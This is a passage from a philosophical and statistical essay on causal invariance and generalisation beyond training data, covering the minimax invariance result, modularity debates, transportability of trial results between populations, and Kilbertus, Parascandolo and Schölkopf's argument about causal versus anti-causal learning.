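The computer scientist Judea Pearl credits Haavelmo, as Kawalec reports, with reading the equations of an economic model as hypothetical experiments. In Pearl's own framework each equation represents one mechanism, so an intervention replaces one equation. The same idea has a form in terms of probabilities. If no variable causes itself through a loop, and the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution of all the variables is a product with one factor for each mechanism. In the example of smoking and tar:

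P(smoking, tar, cancer) = P(smoking) × P(tar | smoking) × P(cancer | tar)

The tobacco tax replaces the first factor and the cigarette filter the second.

This product implies that the distribution of a variable given its direct causes does not change under interventions on all the other variables. Let Y be the target and D its direct causes, and suppose that interventions have replaced any or all of the factors except Y's own. Let P be the distribution before the interventions and P′ the distribution after them.

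1. Arrange the variables so that causes come before their effects. Add up the new joint distribution over all the values of the variables that come after Y. Each of their factors sums to 1, so they drop out.
2. What remains is P(Y | D) multiplied by the new distribution of the variables that come before Y. Adding up over those that are not in D gives P′(Y, D) = P(Y | D) × P′(D).
3. Dividing both sides by P′(D) gives P′(Y | D) = P(Y | D).

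This is why the cancer rate among people in the town with tar deposits stayed at 10% under both the tax and the filters. The result also holds for values of D outside the support of the training data, although the data cannot show what P(Y | D) is for those values.

In the simplest case, with one cause and one effect, the joint distribution is P(cause) × P(effect | cause). Under the principle of independence of cause and mechanism (ICM), the second factor stays the same when the first changes. Independence here means that one factor can change without the other, even though the cause and the effect themselves are usually strongly dependent.

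The rules of probability equally allow us to write the distribution of tar and cancer in the reverse order, as P(cancer) × P(tar | cancer). Before the tax, about 76% of the town's cancer patients had tar deposits. After it, about 47% do, although the way tar causes cancer has not changed. This one intervention on smoking changes both factors in the reversed product. So the claim that particular factors will stay the same comes from the causal diagram, and data from a single environment may not be enough to choose the diagram. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two linear systems that imply the same correlations among three measured variables, but an intervention on the second variable would change the third in only one of them.

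### When it pays to ignore an effect

Suppose that a hospital wants to predict how severe a patient's disease is (Y) from the patient's exposure to a toxin (X₁) and a symptom score (X₂). Exposure causes the disease and the disease causes the symptom:

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = *g*Y + noise

X₁ and both noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number *g* measures how strongly the disease shows in the symptom, and it is 1 in the training data.

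The causal predictor uses exposure alone and predicts that Y equals X₁. Its error is the noise in Y, so its mean squared error is 1. The all-features predictor also uses the symptom, and its best formula is (X₁ + X₂)/2. In the training data, X₁ and X₂ each differ from Y by an independent error of variance 1, so averaging them cuts the mean squared error to 0.5. The all-features predictor would therefore perform better on new patients from the same hospital.

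If *g* changes, the mean squared error of the all-features predictor becomes (*g*² − 3*g* + 3)/2. The causal predictor's error stays at 1, because *g* does not appear in the equation for Y.

| New environment | Causal predictor | All-features predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No change (*g* = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Symptom responds more strongly (*g* = 1.5) | 1 | 0.375 |
| Symptom unrelated to the disease (*g* = 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
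| Symptom reversed (*g* = −1) | 1 | 3.5 |
| Exposure protects (Y = −X₁ + noise, *g* = 1) | 5 | 1.5 |

The all-features predictor is better for every *g* between about 0.38 and 2.62, so ignoring the symptom improves predictions only if *g* changes a good deal. A moderate increase in *g* makes the all-features predictor more accurate than it was in training. A change in exposure alone doesn't affect its accuracy. If the next hospital's patients have ten times the exposure, X₁ and X₂ still differ from Y by the same independent errors, and the predictor's error is still 0.5. The causal predictor can do better only when something changes the mechanism that produces the symptom.

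That advantage can be very large, since the all-features predictor's error grows without limit as *g* moves away from this range. Statisticians express this as a minimax result, which Bühlmann (2020) states for linear models in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*. Among all linear predictors, the one that uses the true causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case mean squared error over all environments that leave Y's mechanism unchanged, however much they change everything else.

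In the hospital example, one possible environment has *g* = 0. The symptom there is pure noise, so no predictor can get its error below 1. The causal predictor has an error of 1 in every environment, so no predictor can have a smaller worst-case error, and any predictor that gives weight to the symptom has a larger one.

### What the minimax result takes for granted

The result depends on several assumptions and can fail badly without them. One is that the analyst has measured every direct cause of Y. An unmeasured cause becomes part of the noise, so the noise changes if that cause does. Haavelmo described this danger by distinguishing a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. Potential influence is how much Y would change if the factor did, and factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular body of data the factor accounts for. A factor that has never varied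 has no factual influence, however large its potential influence. An analyst looking at the data will see no reason to include it, and the prediction will fail the first time it changes. Haavelmo thought that economists often faced this problem, because observed relations tend to look simpler than one would expect from theory.

Another assumption is that there is no hidden confounding, meaning that nothing unmeasured affects both Y and the variables used to predict it. Suppose that a genetic trait H raises both exposure and severity, so that X₁ = H + noise and Y = X₁ + H + noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. A regression of Y on X₁ has a slope of 1.5, which is higher than the causal slope of 1 because high exposure is partly a sign of the trait. Its mean squared error is 1.5, but this rises to 2.5 if an intervention sets exposure independently of the trait without changing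 how much exposure varies. The causal slope has an error of 2 both before and after the intervention. So a predictor that uses only a direct cause can still become less accurate in a new environment if its slope was estimated from observational data.

The analyst must also expect a wide enough range of environments. If *g* could vary only between 0.5 and 2, the all-features predictor's error would never exceed 0.875, and the causal predictor would no longer be the best choice even for someone who cared only about the worst case. For changes of limited strength, Bühlmann describes a compromise called anchor regression. The analyst chooses a number for how strong future shifts may be relative to those in the training data. If the number is 1, the method is ordinary regression. With a larger number, the method favours predictors whose errors vary less with the environment. The environments may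 even act directly on Y or on hidden variables, provided that future shifts act in the same directions as past ones. However, anchor regression does not in general find the causal coefficients, and Bühlmann calls what it does find a "diluted form of causality".

The most important assumption for induction is that Y's own mechanism, including the distribution of its noise, is the same in every environment. In the last row of the table, this assumption fails because exposure has become protective, perhaps through a treatment that doctors give only to exposed patients. The causal predictor now gets the direction of the effect wrong and has an error of 5. The all-features predictor has an error of only 1.5, because the symptom still reflects the disease and partly corrects the mistake. If *g* stays at 1, the all-features predictor is better whatever the new effect of exposure is, so a doctor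 who ignored symptoms in order to be robust would predict less accurately than one who used them when the disease itself had changed.

The proof that P(Y | direct causes) is invariant across environments, which Bühlmann calls "trivial", assumes that Y's equation is the same in all environments, observed and unobserved. This assumption is important for Hume's problem because the data can support it only for the observed environments, and the theorem gives no reason to extend it to the others. A hospital that relies on the causal predictor must still assume that the disease's mechanism persists.

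### Whether generalisation requires causal structure

A stronger claim is that only causal structure can support prediction outside the training distribution. Fokoué argues for this in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) with what he calls a Statistical Necessity Theorem. He divides features into causally invariant ones and "spurious" ones, whose relation to Y differs between environments. According to the theorem, a predictor that uses only the causal features keeps its worst-case error at R*, the smallest error achievable with the causal mechanism, however the environments vary. Any predictor that uses a spurious feature has a higher worst-case error.

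The second of these claims restates the invariance result and relies on the same premise. Fokoué assumes in his proof that changes of environment leave Y's structural equation unaffected, which excludes the last row of the table. His theorem therefore gives no more reason than Bühlmann's to expect the equation to persist.

Fokoué's first claim, about necessity, is false as he states it. He argues that if a feature's relation to Y changes in some environment, a predictor that uses the feature will have excess error there. In the hospital example, the symptom counts as spurious if *g* varies. But while *g* varies between 0.5 and 2, the all-features predictor's error never exceeds 0.875. The predictor uses a spurious feature in environments that differ from its training data, yet its error in every one of them is below R*, which is 1. The proof also treats any feature with an invariant relation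 to Y as a cause of Y. If the environments differ only in ways that do not affect exposure, disease or symptom, the relation between symptom and disease will be invariant, but the symptom will still not cause the disease.

Fokoué could repair the first claim by requiring the set of environments to include one with *g* = 0. Every predictor that gives weight to the symptom would then have an error above 1 in at least one environment. But the theorem would then concern severe interventions on the effects of Y, and much generalisation beyond the training distribution involves milder changes.

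Fokoué might reply that a limit on *g* is a causal assumption, since it concerns the mechanism that produces the symptom. This is a fair point, but it changes his thesis, which would no longer support his advice to predict from the causes of Y alone. Someone who knows that the symptom's mechanism is fairly stable has a good reason to use the symptom. Fokoué is more convincing when he compares his theorem with the "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning, on which no method can succeed in every possible environment without prior knowledge. Some assumption has to connect the training data with the new environment, but it does not follow that it must be the one he favours.

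### Mechanisms that cannot change separately

The derivation above allows one factor of the distribution to change while the others stay the same. Philosophers call a system with this property modular. Pearl builds modularity into his framework, and Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman have defended versions of it as a general feature of causation. Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that many causal systems are not modular.

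Her main example is a toaster. When the toast is done, a catch releases a lever, and the lever's movement pushes up the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The lever plainly causes the rack to move. But the rack is bolted to the lever, so as long as the toaster is intact, nothing can move the rack without moving the lever. She also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing them all. If causes had to be separately changeable, we would have to accept one of two unattractive conclusions, either that no one could build such a device or that the events inside it would not be causes and effects.

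Hausman answers that people usually mention only part of a complete cause. The lever may move both the rack and the circuit breaker, but the rack also depends on its bolts, and the breaker does not. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes the machine a toaster of this design, so they help explain why its causal laws hold. Hausman needs a further cause that operates under those laws. Interfering with the bolts would typically destroy the relation between lever and rack, but modularity requires something that moves the rack by itself.

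Pearl defends modularity by arguing that without it, claims about what would have happened under different conditions are ambiguous. Cartwright answers that any rule that always gives a definite verdict would remove the ambiguity, and that people understand such claims perfectly well about systems that nobody has shown to be modular. She adds that medical researchers manage without a perfectly clean intervention. They give the control group a placebo so that patients' hopes are about equal in both groups, rather than looking for a way to give the drug without raising hopes.

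Woodward's reply depends on what "can change" means. In his 1997 paper he had already said that an intervention need not be physically possible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he suggests that a theory need only describe the intervention coherently and determine what would follow from it. By that standard the toaster is not a counterexample, because an engineer can easily work out what would happen if something lifted the rack while the lever stayed still, even if nothing could do this to an intact toaster. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward concede that Cartwright exposed gaps in one of their earlier arguments and reconstruct it, but they find some of her criticisms unpersuasive.

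Woodward's reply is plausible as an account of what causal claims mean, but it helps less with prediction, because a hospital or a central bank will face only the changes that actually happen. Cartwright observes elsewhere that her theorems linking invariance with causation do not require anyone to set variables at will, but they do require specific kinds of variation to be possible in nature. If real changes occur together, P(Y | direct causes) may change even though we can imagine them separately. For example, dropping the toaster may bend the rack and jam the lever at once.

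A causal predictor has no advantage if the lever, the rack and the circuit breaker always move together. The break in the circuit then predicts that the toast has popped up exactly as well as the lever's movement does, although only the lever causes the toast to pop up.

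## Carrying a causal conclusion from one population to another

A trial in one city is often the best evidence about what a drug will do in another. The two cities are different environments, so anyone who applies the result to the second city is assuming that some of the mechanisms behind recovery are the same in both. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that writers on this problem usually list threats, meaning ways generalising can go wrong, and rarely say what would make it legitimate. They suspect that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

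In their own method, the analyst has experimental data from a source population but only observational data from the target population. She puts her assumptions into a causal diagram, then works out whether the diagram and the data together determine the effect's value in the target. If they do, the effect is transportable.

### Marking where two populations may differ

The analyst begins with one causal diagram for both populations. Wherever a variable's mechanism might differ between them, in its function or in the distribution of its noise, she adds an extra node, S, with an arrow into that variable. Pearl and Bareinboim call the result a selection diagram. Here is one for a drug trial in which age affects recovery and the populations have different mixes of ages:

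S → age → recovery ← drug

No arrow runs directly from S to recovery because the analyst assumes that the same mechanism produces recovery in both populations. If she had no reason to think that they shared any mechanism, she would have to draw an arrow from S to every variable, and she could then infer nothing about the target from the source trial.

Let P stand for probabilities in the source and Q for probabilities in the target. The expression do(drug) means that doctors give everyone the drug, rather than leaving patients to choose it. Adding up over the age groups (the sign Σ), the recovery rate in the target is

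Q(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | do(drug), age) × Q(age)

The derivation is short:

1. The target's recovery rate on the drug is the average of the rates in its age groups, weighted by the size of each group: Σ Q(recovery | do(drug), age) × Q(age | do(drug)).
2. Giving people a drug does not change their ages, so Q(age | do(drug)) is just Q(age).
3. S affects recovery only through age. Among people of the same age it therefore makes no difference which population they belong to, so Q(recovery | do(drug), age) = P(recovery | do(drug), age).

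Only step 3 connects the two populations, and it depends entirely on the missing arrow.

The analyst can replace age with any set of measured characteristics that the drug doesn't affect, provided that S has no other route to the outcome once she holds them fixed. She can ignore differences in who chooses to take the drug, because the trial assigned it at random. For more complicated diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) give a procedure in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that decides whether any formula can derive the effect in the target from the available data. If it finds none, the analyst needs further assumptions or an experiment in the target.

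### A drug in two populations

Suppose 80% of young patients and 40% of old patients recover on a drug. The source population is 75% young and the target population is 25% young.

Source: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70

Target, predicted: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50

Applying the source's overall rate to the target would give an error of 20 percentage points. Reweighting corrects this error without anyone in the target having taken the drug.

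Suppose that only 0.2 of the old people in the target would recover if treated. The true rate is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. If 0.3 of the old people there would have recovered untreated, the drug harms the group the analyst expected it to help. Nothing in the source data shows this. A trial ten times as large would estimate 0.8 and 0.4 more precisely, but the prediction would still be 0.50. The target's age mix doesn't reveal it either, since the mix is the same whether old people there recover at a rate of 0.4 or 0.2.

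If the analyst had suspected a difference, she would have drawn an arrow from S to recovery, and the formula would no longer have followed from the diagram. She could then have looked for a variable that accounts for the difference. Suppose that old people with healthy livers recover at 0.5 and those with impaired livers at 0.1, and that 75% of the old in the source have healthy livers but only 25% in the target. The rates for the old are then 0.4 and 0.2, as before. If the trial had recorded liver function, reweighting by both age and liver function would have given the correct answer, 0.35. The analyst would still be assuming that old people with impaired livers respond alike in both populations. A more detailed diagram lets her replace a doubtful assumption with a more plausible one, but she will always need some assumption of this kind.

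### Why the numbers do not choose the formula

In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers record language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect recovery, but it varies with age, and its distribution is different in the target population. If this is because people there learn the language younger, and the age mix is the same, the source's overall recovery rate carries over unchanged. If it is because the target population is older, the rate may need adjusting. Since nobody measured age, the records could look exactly the same in both cases, so the analyst also needs to know why the populations differ.

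Evidence from one population can still be useful for another even when a mechanism between treatment and outcome differs between them. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that supplied food and taught mothers about nutrition. Severe malnutrition among children aged six to 24 months fell by at least a third. Bangladesh started a similar project, but independent reviewers found little reason to believe it had any effect. Families there often used the food to replace meals instead of adding to them. Men did the shopping, and in many households a mother-in-law, not the mother, made the decisions.

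A selection diagram for this case would have an arrow from S to the food that children actually eat. If everything downstream of food eaten works the same way in both places, researchers can use data from Tamil Nadu to estimate the programme's effect at each level of food eaten, and a survey in Bangladesh to estimate how much children in the programme eat. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula for diagrams of this shape that weights the effect at each level of the intermediate variable by how common that level is among treated people in the target population. The formula requires that no unmeasured variable affects both the treatment and the intermediate variable.

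### The extrapolator's circle

An analyst still needs a reason to leave out an arrow from S. She could give the drug to old people in the target and count how many recover, but that would make the source trial unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To know that the source and the target are alike in the ways that matter, she seems to need the knowledge of the target that the inference was meant to supply.

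Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that economists who reweight their results face this circle. Reweighting corrects for differences in how common a characteristic is, but it requires the characteristic to have the same influence in both populations. Extra teaching might help pupils in one school system and hold them back in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Adjusting for the number of pupils who receive extra teaching would then make the prediction worse. Economists could check whether the influence is the same by running an experiment in the second population, but that experiment would directly measure the effect they wanted to predict.

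One way to avoid the circle is what Steel calls simple induction, which assumes that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. It has some empirical support in toxicology. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, report that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species does so in a second about 75% of the time. But this means that extrapolation fails about a quarter of the time even between closely related species in similar experiments, and humans differ from rats much more than mice do. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, also points out that under simple induction, ignorance would make extrapolation easier to justify, because the less people know about two populations, the fewer reasons they have to suspect a difference.

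### Comparing only the doubtful stages

Steel answers that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. In what he calls comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, stage by stage. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. If every influence on the outcome must pass through one late stage, a bottleneck, they may need to compare only that stage, because any earlier difference that mattered would show up there.

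His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but not, as far as researchers had found, in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer too, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the disease. A trial that fed people the poison would have been unethical, so it mattered whether humans respond to it more like rats or more like mice.

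Researchers compared how the three species process the poison. In the first phase of metabolism, all three convert it into the same product, though mice do so faster. In the second phase, mice detoxify that product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats the product binds to DNA in liver cells and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that the rat was the better model, and this conclusion did not require anyone to observe the whole route from poison to tumour in a human.

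This kind of argument supports a weaker conclusion than the reweighting formula does. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that Steel's theorem concerns whether a cause raises the chance of an effect in the target, not by how much. The theorem assumes that the routes from cause to effect in the source don't counteract one another, and that at least some members of the target population have the mechanism intact.

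### Whether Steel escapes the circle

Howick and colleagues think that Steel does not escape the circle. They argue that researchers established the similarity between rats and humans by studying human material, so the rat experiments were redundant once those studies existed. But they also complain that the human evidence Steel cites came from blood samples in the laboratory and not from patients. This complaint weakens the charge of redundancy, because blood samples can show how human tissue handles the poison but not that anyone gets cancer as a result. The rat experiments supply that part of the argument. Steel therefore seems to escape the circle in this case, though only by assuming that the stages nobody compared work in much the same way in both species. He says himself that judgements about where differences are likely rest on induction from related organisms.

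Those judgements can be wrong. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors to suppress extra heartbeats, which they believed led to sudden death. In a randomised trial that Howick and colleagues describe, 4.5% of patients on two of these drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, against 1.2% on placebo. The drugs had set off a harmful process that nobody suspected. Researchers who treated extra heartbeats as the bottleneck could have compared that stage perfectly in two populations and still missed the danger. Laboratory results may also fail to predict what happens in patients. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of liver enzymes that break down many steroids. Yet in a clinical study it didn't appear to lower the concentrations of the steroids measured.

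Steel's question was whether aflatoxin, which people were already eating, had caused existing cases of liver cancer. Governments more often want to predict the effect of something they have never tried, and Khosrowi argues that this raises a different difficulty. Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them over their beds. In another region, people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever had a net, statistics from that region can't show how people would use one. Khosrowi suggests asking them, and testing the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes. People may misjudge or misreport what they would do, but their answers can reveal an important difference between the regions before anyone hands out nets.

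Evidence about mechanisms may be better at revealing such differences than at ruling them out. *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* (Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021) argues that one relevant difference is enough to undermine an extrapolation, whereas no list of similarities excludes an unknown process that cancels the effect. For example, exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but other people who exercise may get hungrier and eat more, replacing the calories they burn. Knowledge of mechanisms can still give useful warning. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients in ordinary practice. Howick and colleagues note that doctors had reason to suspect trouble, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people have reduced liver function.

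Pérez-González and Iranzo go too far, however, when they add that a relevant difference rules out extrapolation even if researchers understand that difference in detail. They allow that researchers might then work out the target's causal relation in some other way. But that other way may still rely on evidence from the source, as it would in Bangladesh if the only difference were how much of the food children ate.

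### The assumption that remains

A selection diagram replaces the vague phrase "in the relevant respects" in the uniformity principle with a list of what must be the same in both populations and what may differ. In the drug example, patients of the same age must have the same chance of recovery on the drug in both populations. The populations may differ in their age mix, in who would choose to take the drug, and in anything else that makes no difference to recovery at a given age. This assumption is much narrower than the uniformity of nature, and a doctor who knows that livers weaken with age can say exactly where it might fail.

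It is still an inductive premise about people nobody has treated, and the philosopher John Norton thinks all induction depends on local premises of this kind. Pearl and Bareinboim take such premises as given. They admit that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is "more demanding" than knowing the causal diagram of either one, and they consider this knowledge necessary for any attempt to justify carrying results from one population to the other.

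## The argument of Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf

In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) try to explain why a mechanism shared by two populations should work the same way on inputs nobody has tried, and why a model trained on data should be able to find it. They think we can often expect a model to extrapolate if it predicts effects from causes, but that we have no such reason to trust a model that predicts causes from effects.

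### Causal and anti-causal prediction

The distinction between causal and anti-causal prediction goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). Causal prediction infers an effect from its cause, while anti-causal prediction infers a cause from its effect, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. Kilbertus and colleagues think that most machine-learning tasks are anti-causal. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image, and the classifier has to infer the intended digit from the image.

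Weak generalisation is success on new data from the same distribution as the training data. It amounts to filling gaps, because a growing sample eventually covers the distribution's whole support, and theorems guarantee it for suitable methods. Strong generalisation is success on inputs outside the support. People expect a good classifier to recognise a 7 with a dash through its stem even if no 7 in the training data has one, but those theorems don't guarantee that it will. Kilbertus and colleagues complain that researchers have come to believe that enough data and a powerful enough model can learn anything. They say this belief is "just a leap of faith" outside the support.

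### The premises

They then suggest what could justify the leap. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Universal, continuous laws or mechanisms govern the world. They call this the law of continuity, after an axiom of Leibniz's that nature makes no jumps.
2. ICM holds, so P(E | C) stays the same even if the distribution of C changes to one with a different support.
3. A model trained on the mechanism's inputs and outputs does more than imitate the mechanism on the support. It approximately identifies it. They call this an "intuitive belief".
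4. So a model that predicts E from C can be expected to generalise strongly, at least in some cases.
5. P(C | E) usually does change when the distribution of C changes, and a well-behaved function can have a badly behaved inverse.
6. So these premises give no reason to expect strong generalisation from a model that predicts C directly from E.

The statistician Vladimir Vapnik distinguished imitating a mechanism from identifying it. A model imitates a mechanism if it makes accurate predictions for the kinds of input it was trained on. It identifies the mechanism if it has found the function that produces the effects, so its predictions will be accurate for other kinds of input too. The argument also assumes that no hidden variable affects both C and E.

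### Two functions that agree on the data

Suppose that C is the dose of a drug and E is its benefit, and that every patient so far has taken a dose between 0 and 1. Here are two possible mechanisms:

*f*(c) = c

*g*(c) = c up to 1, and 2 − c beyond it

Both *f* and *g* are continuous, and they agree on every dose from 0 to 1. At a dose of 3, *f* gives a benefit of 3, but *g* gives −1, which means the drug does harm. No amount of data from the support can distinguish them, even if the measurements are perfect. ICM doesn't help either, because *f* and *g* could each be a mechanism that stays the same whatever doses people take.

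Requiring the function to be smooth would rule out *g*, which has a corner at 1, but it would not solve the problem. Some smooth functions equal c up to 1 and then bend down to −1 at 3. Polynomials and sines belong to a narrower class, the analytic functions, and any two of these that agree exactly on an interval agree everywhere. But real data are never exact. The functions c and c + 0.001c²⁰ are both analytic and differ by at most 0.001 between 0 and 1, but at c = 3 they differ by about 3.5 million.

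*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) states the general condition for extending a causal function beyond the support. Even someone who knows the function perfectly on the support must assume that it belongs to a class whose members are fixed by their values there. Straight lines form such a class, and so do functions that continue in a straight line beyond the support. If the class is flexible enough, the assumption is necessary as well as sufficient.

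A weaker assumption, that the slope of the function never exceeds K in either direction, gives a weaker guarantee. If an intervention sets C to a value at a distance δ from the support, the squared error of a function that is right on the support can exceed the best possible by at most 4δ²K². With a maximum slope of 1 and a dose of 3, which is 2 away from the support, the limit is 16. Someone who predicts with *g* when the truth is *f* makes an error of 4, whose square is 16. (The theorem requires the corner of *g* to be rounded off, but the squared error can still come as close to 16 as one likes.) A limit on the slope therefore keeps the excess error small just outside the support but allows it to grow further away.

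The argument therefore depends mostly on the intuitive belief. A program that fits straight lines will choose *f* whether the drug follows *f* or *g*, since the data look the same in both cases. The program has identified the mechanism if the drug follows *f*, but has only imitated it if the drug follows *g*.

The word "universal" matters more than "continuous" in the law of continuity. If universal laws govern the world, unobserved cases obey the same laws as observed ones. The intuitive belief is that the trained model has learned the right law. Together, the law of continuity and this belief amount to a uniformity principle. Kilbertus and colleagues openly call the law of continuity an "informal observation" and say they are taking an optimistic viewpoint.

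### Whether trained models identify mechanisms

The intuitive belief is at least partly testable. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws, so the right answer was known. The model predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small dataset that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If the model had already learned something like Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to get the other forces right.

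The model's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they found a nonsensical law of gravitation, and different samples of solar systems produced different laws. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb. The experiment shows that accurate prediction of new orbits is weak evidence that a model has identified the mechanism behind them. But one specially trained network doesn't show that no network could do better, and a model might represent a law without being able to use it in a new task.

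In 2018, Kilbertus and colleagues based part of their case for the asymmetry on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model confidently wrong. They wrote that, as far as they knew, researchers had demonstrated them only in anti-causal tasks like image classification. They attributed the one apparent exception, an attack on a generative model, to the part of the model that infers causes from effects.

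That is no longer the case, because engineers now use neural networks as fast substitutes for physical simulations to make causal predictions, such as how a fluid will flow from its starting state. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) describes a finding by Roy and colleagues that a tiny change in the input can send such a network's prediction far from the truth, even though the physical equation's answer barely changes. *Staying on the Attractor* (2026) reports a similar result from Chen and colleagues, who tested two types of network on three two-dimensional flows. So a model trained on a well-behaved mechanism can still be very sensitive to small changes in its input.

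The usual remedy also takes more work in this direction. Someone training an image classifier can alter a picture of a cat slightly and keep the label "cat". But if an engineer alters the starting state of a fluid, the correct answer changes too, and she has to run a new simulation to find it.

### Why the reverse direction can be harder

The tobacco tax example illustrates the first half of the case against anti-causal prediction, because a model that learned to infer tar from cancer before the tax would have been inaccurate after it.

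For the second half, Kilbertus and colleagues collect examples of functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Many come from the theory of ill-posed problems, in which a small change in the data produces a large change in the solution. If E = C/100, for example, an error of 0.1 in measuring E leads to an error of 10 in C. Scientists later found important real-life problems of this kind, although the mathematician Jacques Hadamard had thought there were none.

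Other examples come from computer science. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from their product. Cryptographers rely on such one-way functions, although no one has proved that any exist. Adding up a chosen subset of a list of numbers is also easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a subset with a given total. An inverse may also be hard to write down. The function c + sin(c) has an inverse, but it can't be written as a formula using the standard functions.

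These examples show that inverting a mechanism can be difficult, but not that causes and effects always differ in this way. If E = 100C, small errors grow a hundredfold in the causal direction and shrink in the other. If E = C, both directions are equally easy. Many of the examples also concern computing time, whereas the problem with *f* and *g* was a lack of evidence. Someone who knows how to multiply can factorise any number given enough time, but someone who has seen only doses below 1 lacks the information to predict the effect of a dose of 3, however long they spend computing.

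Difficulty has some bearing on extrapolation if learning methods prefer simple functions. When the mechanism is simple and its inverse is complicated, such a method is more likely to find the right function in the causal direction. In the other direction, it might learn a simpler function that approximates the inverse well on the support but is wrong everywhere else.

Kilbertus and colleagues admit that anti-causal learning often works well. Some inverses are no harder than the original function, and a classifier needs to recover only a coarse feature of the cause. It can recognise a handwritten 7 without reconstructing the state of the writer's brain.

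Anti-causal learning even has an advantage in that it can benefit from unlabelled data, meaning inputs without the right answers. Schölkopf and colleagues argued that if the inputs are causes, then by ICM their distribution carries no information about the mechanism that turns them into effects. If the inputs are effects, their distribution depends on both the causes and the mechanism, so it can be informative about the relation between them. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for moving a model to a new environment. In the models it analyses, unlabelled data from the new environment always help anti-causal prediction but do not help causal prediction.

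### Searching for the cause

To predict causes from effects reliably, Kilbertus and colleagues recommend guessing a cause, using a causal model to work out its effect, and checking whether the result matches the observation. They prove that this works in a simple case (Proposition 1). Suppose someone can query a deterministic causal model *f* on a finite set of possible causes. Then, for any effect *e*, they can find a cause in the set or establish that there is none by trying each cause *c* in turn until *f*(*c*) = *e* or none are left.

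The paper adds, as a corollary, that this procedure "cannot be fooled". To classify a photograph of a cat, a computer could render a large library of objects from every angle until one rendering matched the photograph. Rendering a teapot will never produce a picture of a cat with a little noise added, unless someone exploits a flaw in the renderer. If no object matches, the computer gives no label, which is also correct.

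An exhaustive search is usually far too slow, and with infinitely many causes it might never end. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore suggest training an ordinary anti-causal model to generate likely causes, then checking them with the causal model.

The proposition is true, but it assumes that the causal model is known on its whole domain, including any part outside the support of the training data. So the inductive generalisation has already happened before the search begins. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say that if the model is not known, someone will have to learn it, which may be hard. They expect a learned model to generalise because the causal direction is well behaved, so they are relying on their original premises again.

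The drug shows what happens if the model is wrong. Suppose that only these seven doses are possible, and that any dose above 1 is an overdose:

| Dose | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit according to *f* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Benefit according to *g* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The drug's effect follows *g*, but a doctor who has seen only doses up to 1 believes it follows *f*. A patient takes 1.5 and gets a benefit of 0.5. The doctor searches for a dose that matches this benefit under *f*, finds a perfect match at 0.5, and labels the dose safe. She cannot detect the mistake from anything in the procedure.

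Even a doctor who knows *g* can get the wrong label, because a benefit of 0.5 has two possible causes, 0.5 and 1.5, and the search returns whichever it tries first. Proposition 1 guarantees only that the search finds a cause. So the corollary fails whenever two causes with different labels share an effect. Kilbertus and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming, in a footnote, that each problem has a unique solution, but they are common in practice. A handwritten zero can look exactly like a letter O, and a photograph of a cat can look exactly like a photograph of a very good picture of a cat.

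The same footnote says that the difficulty disappears if the answer is a probability distribution over causes, which one can calculate with Bayes' rule:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

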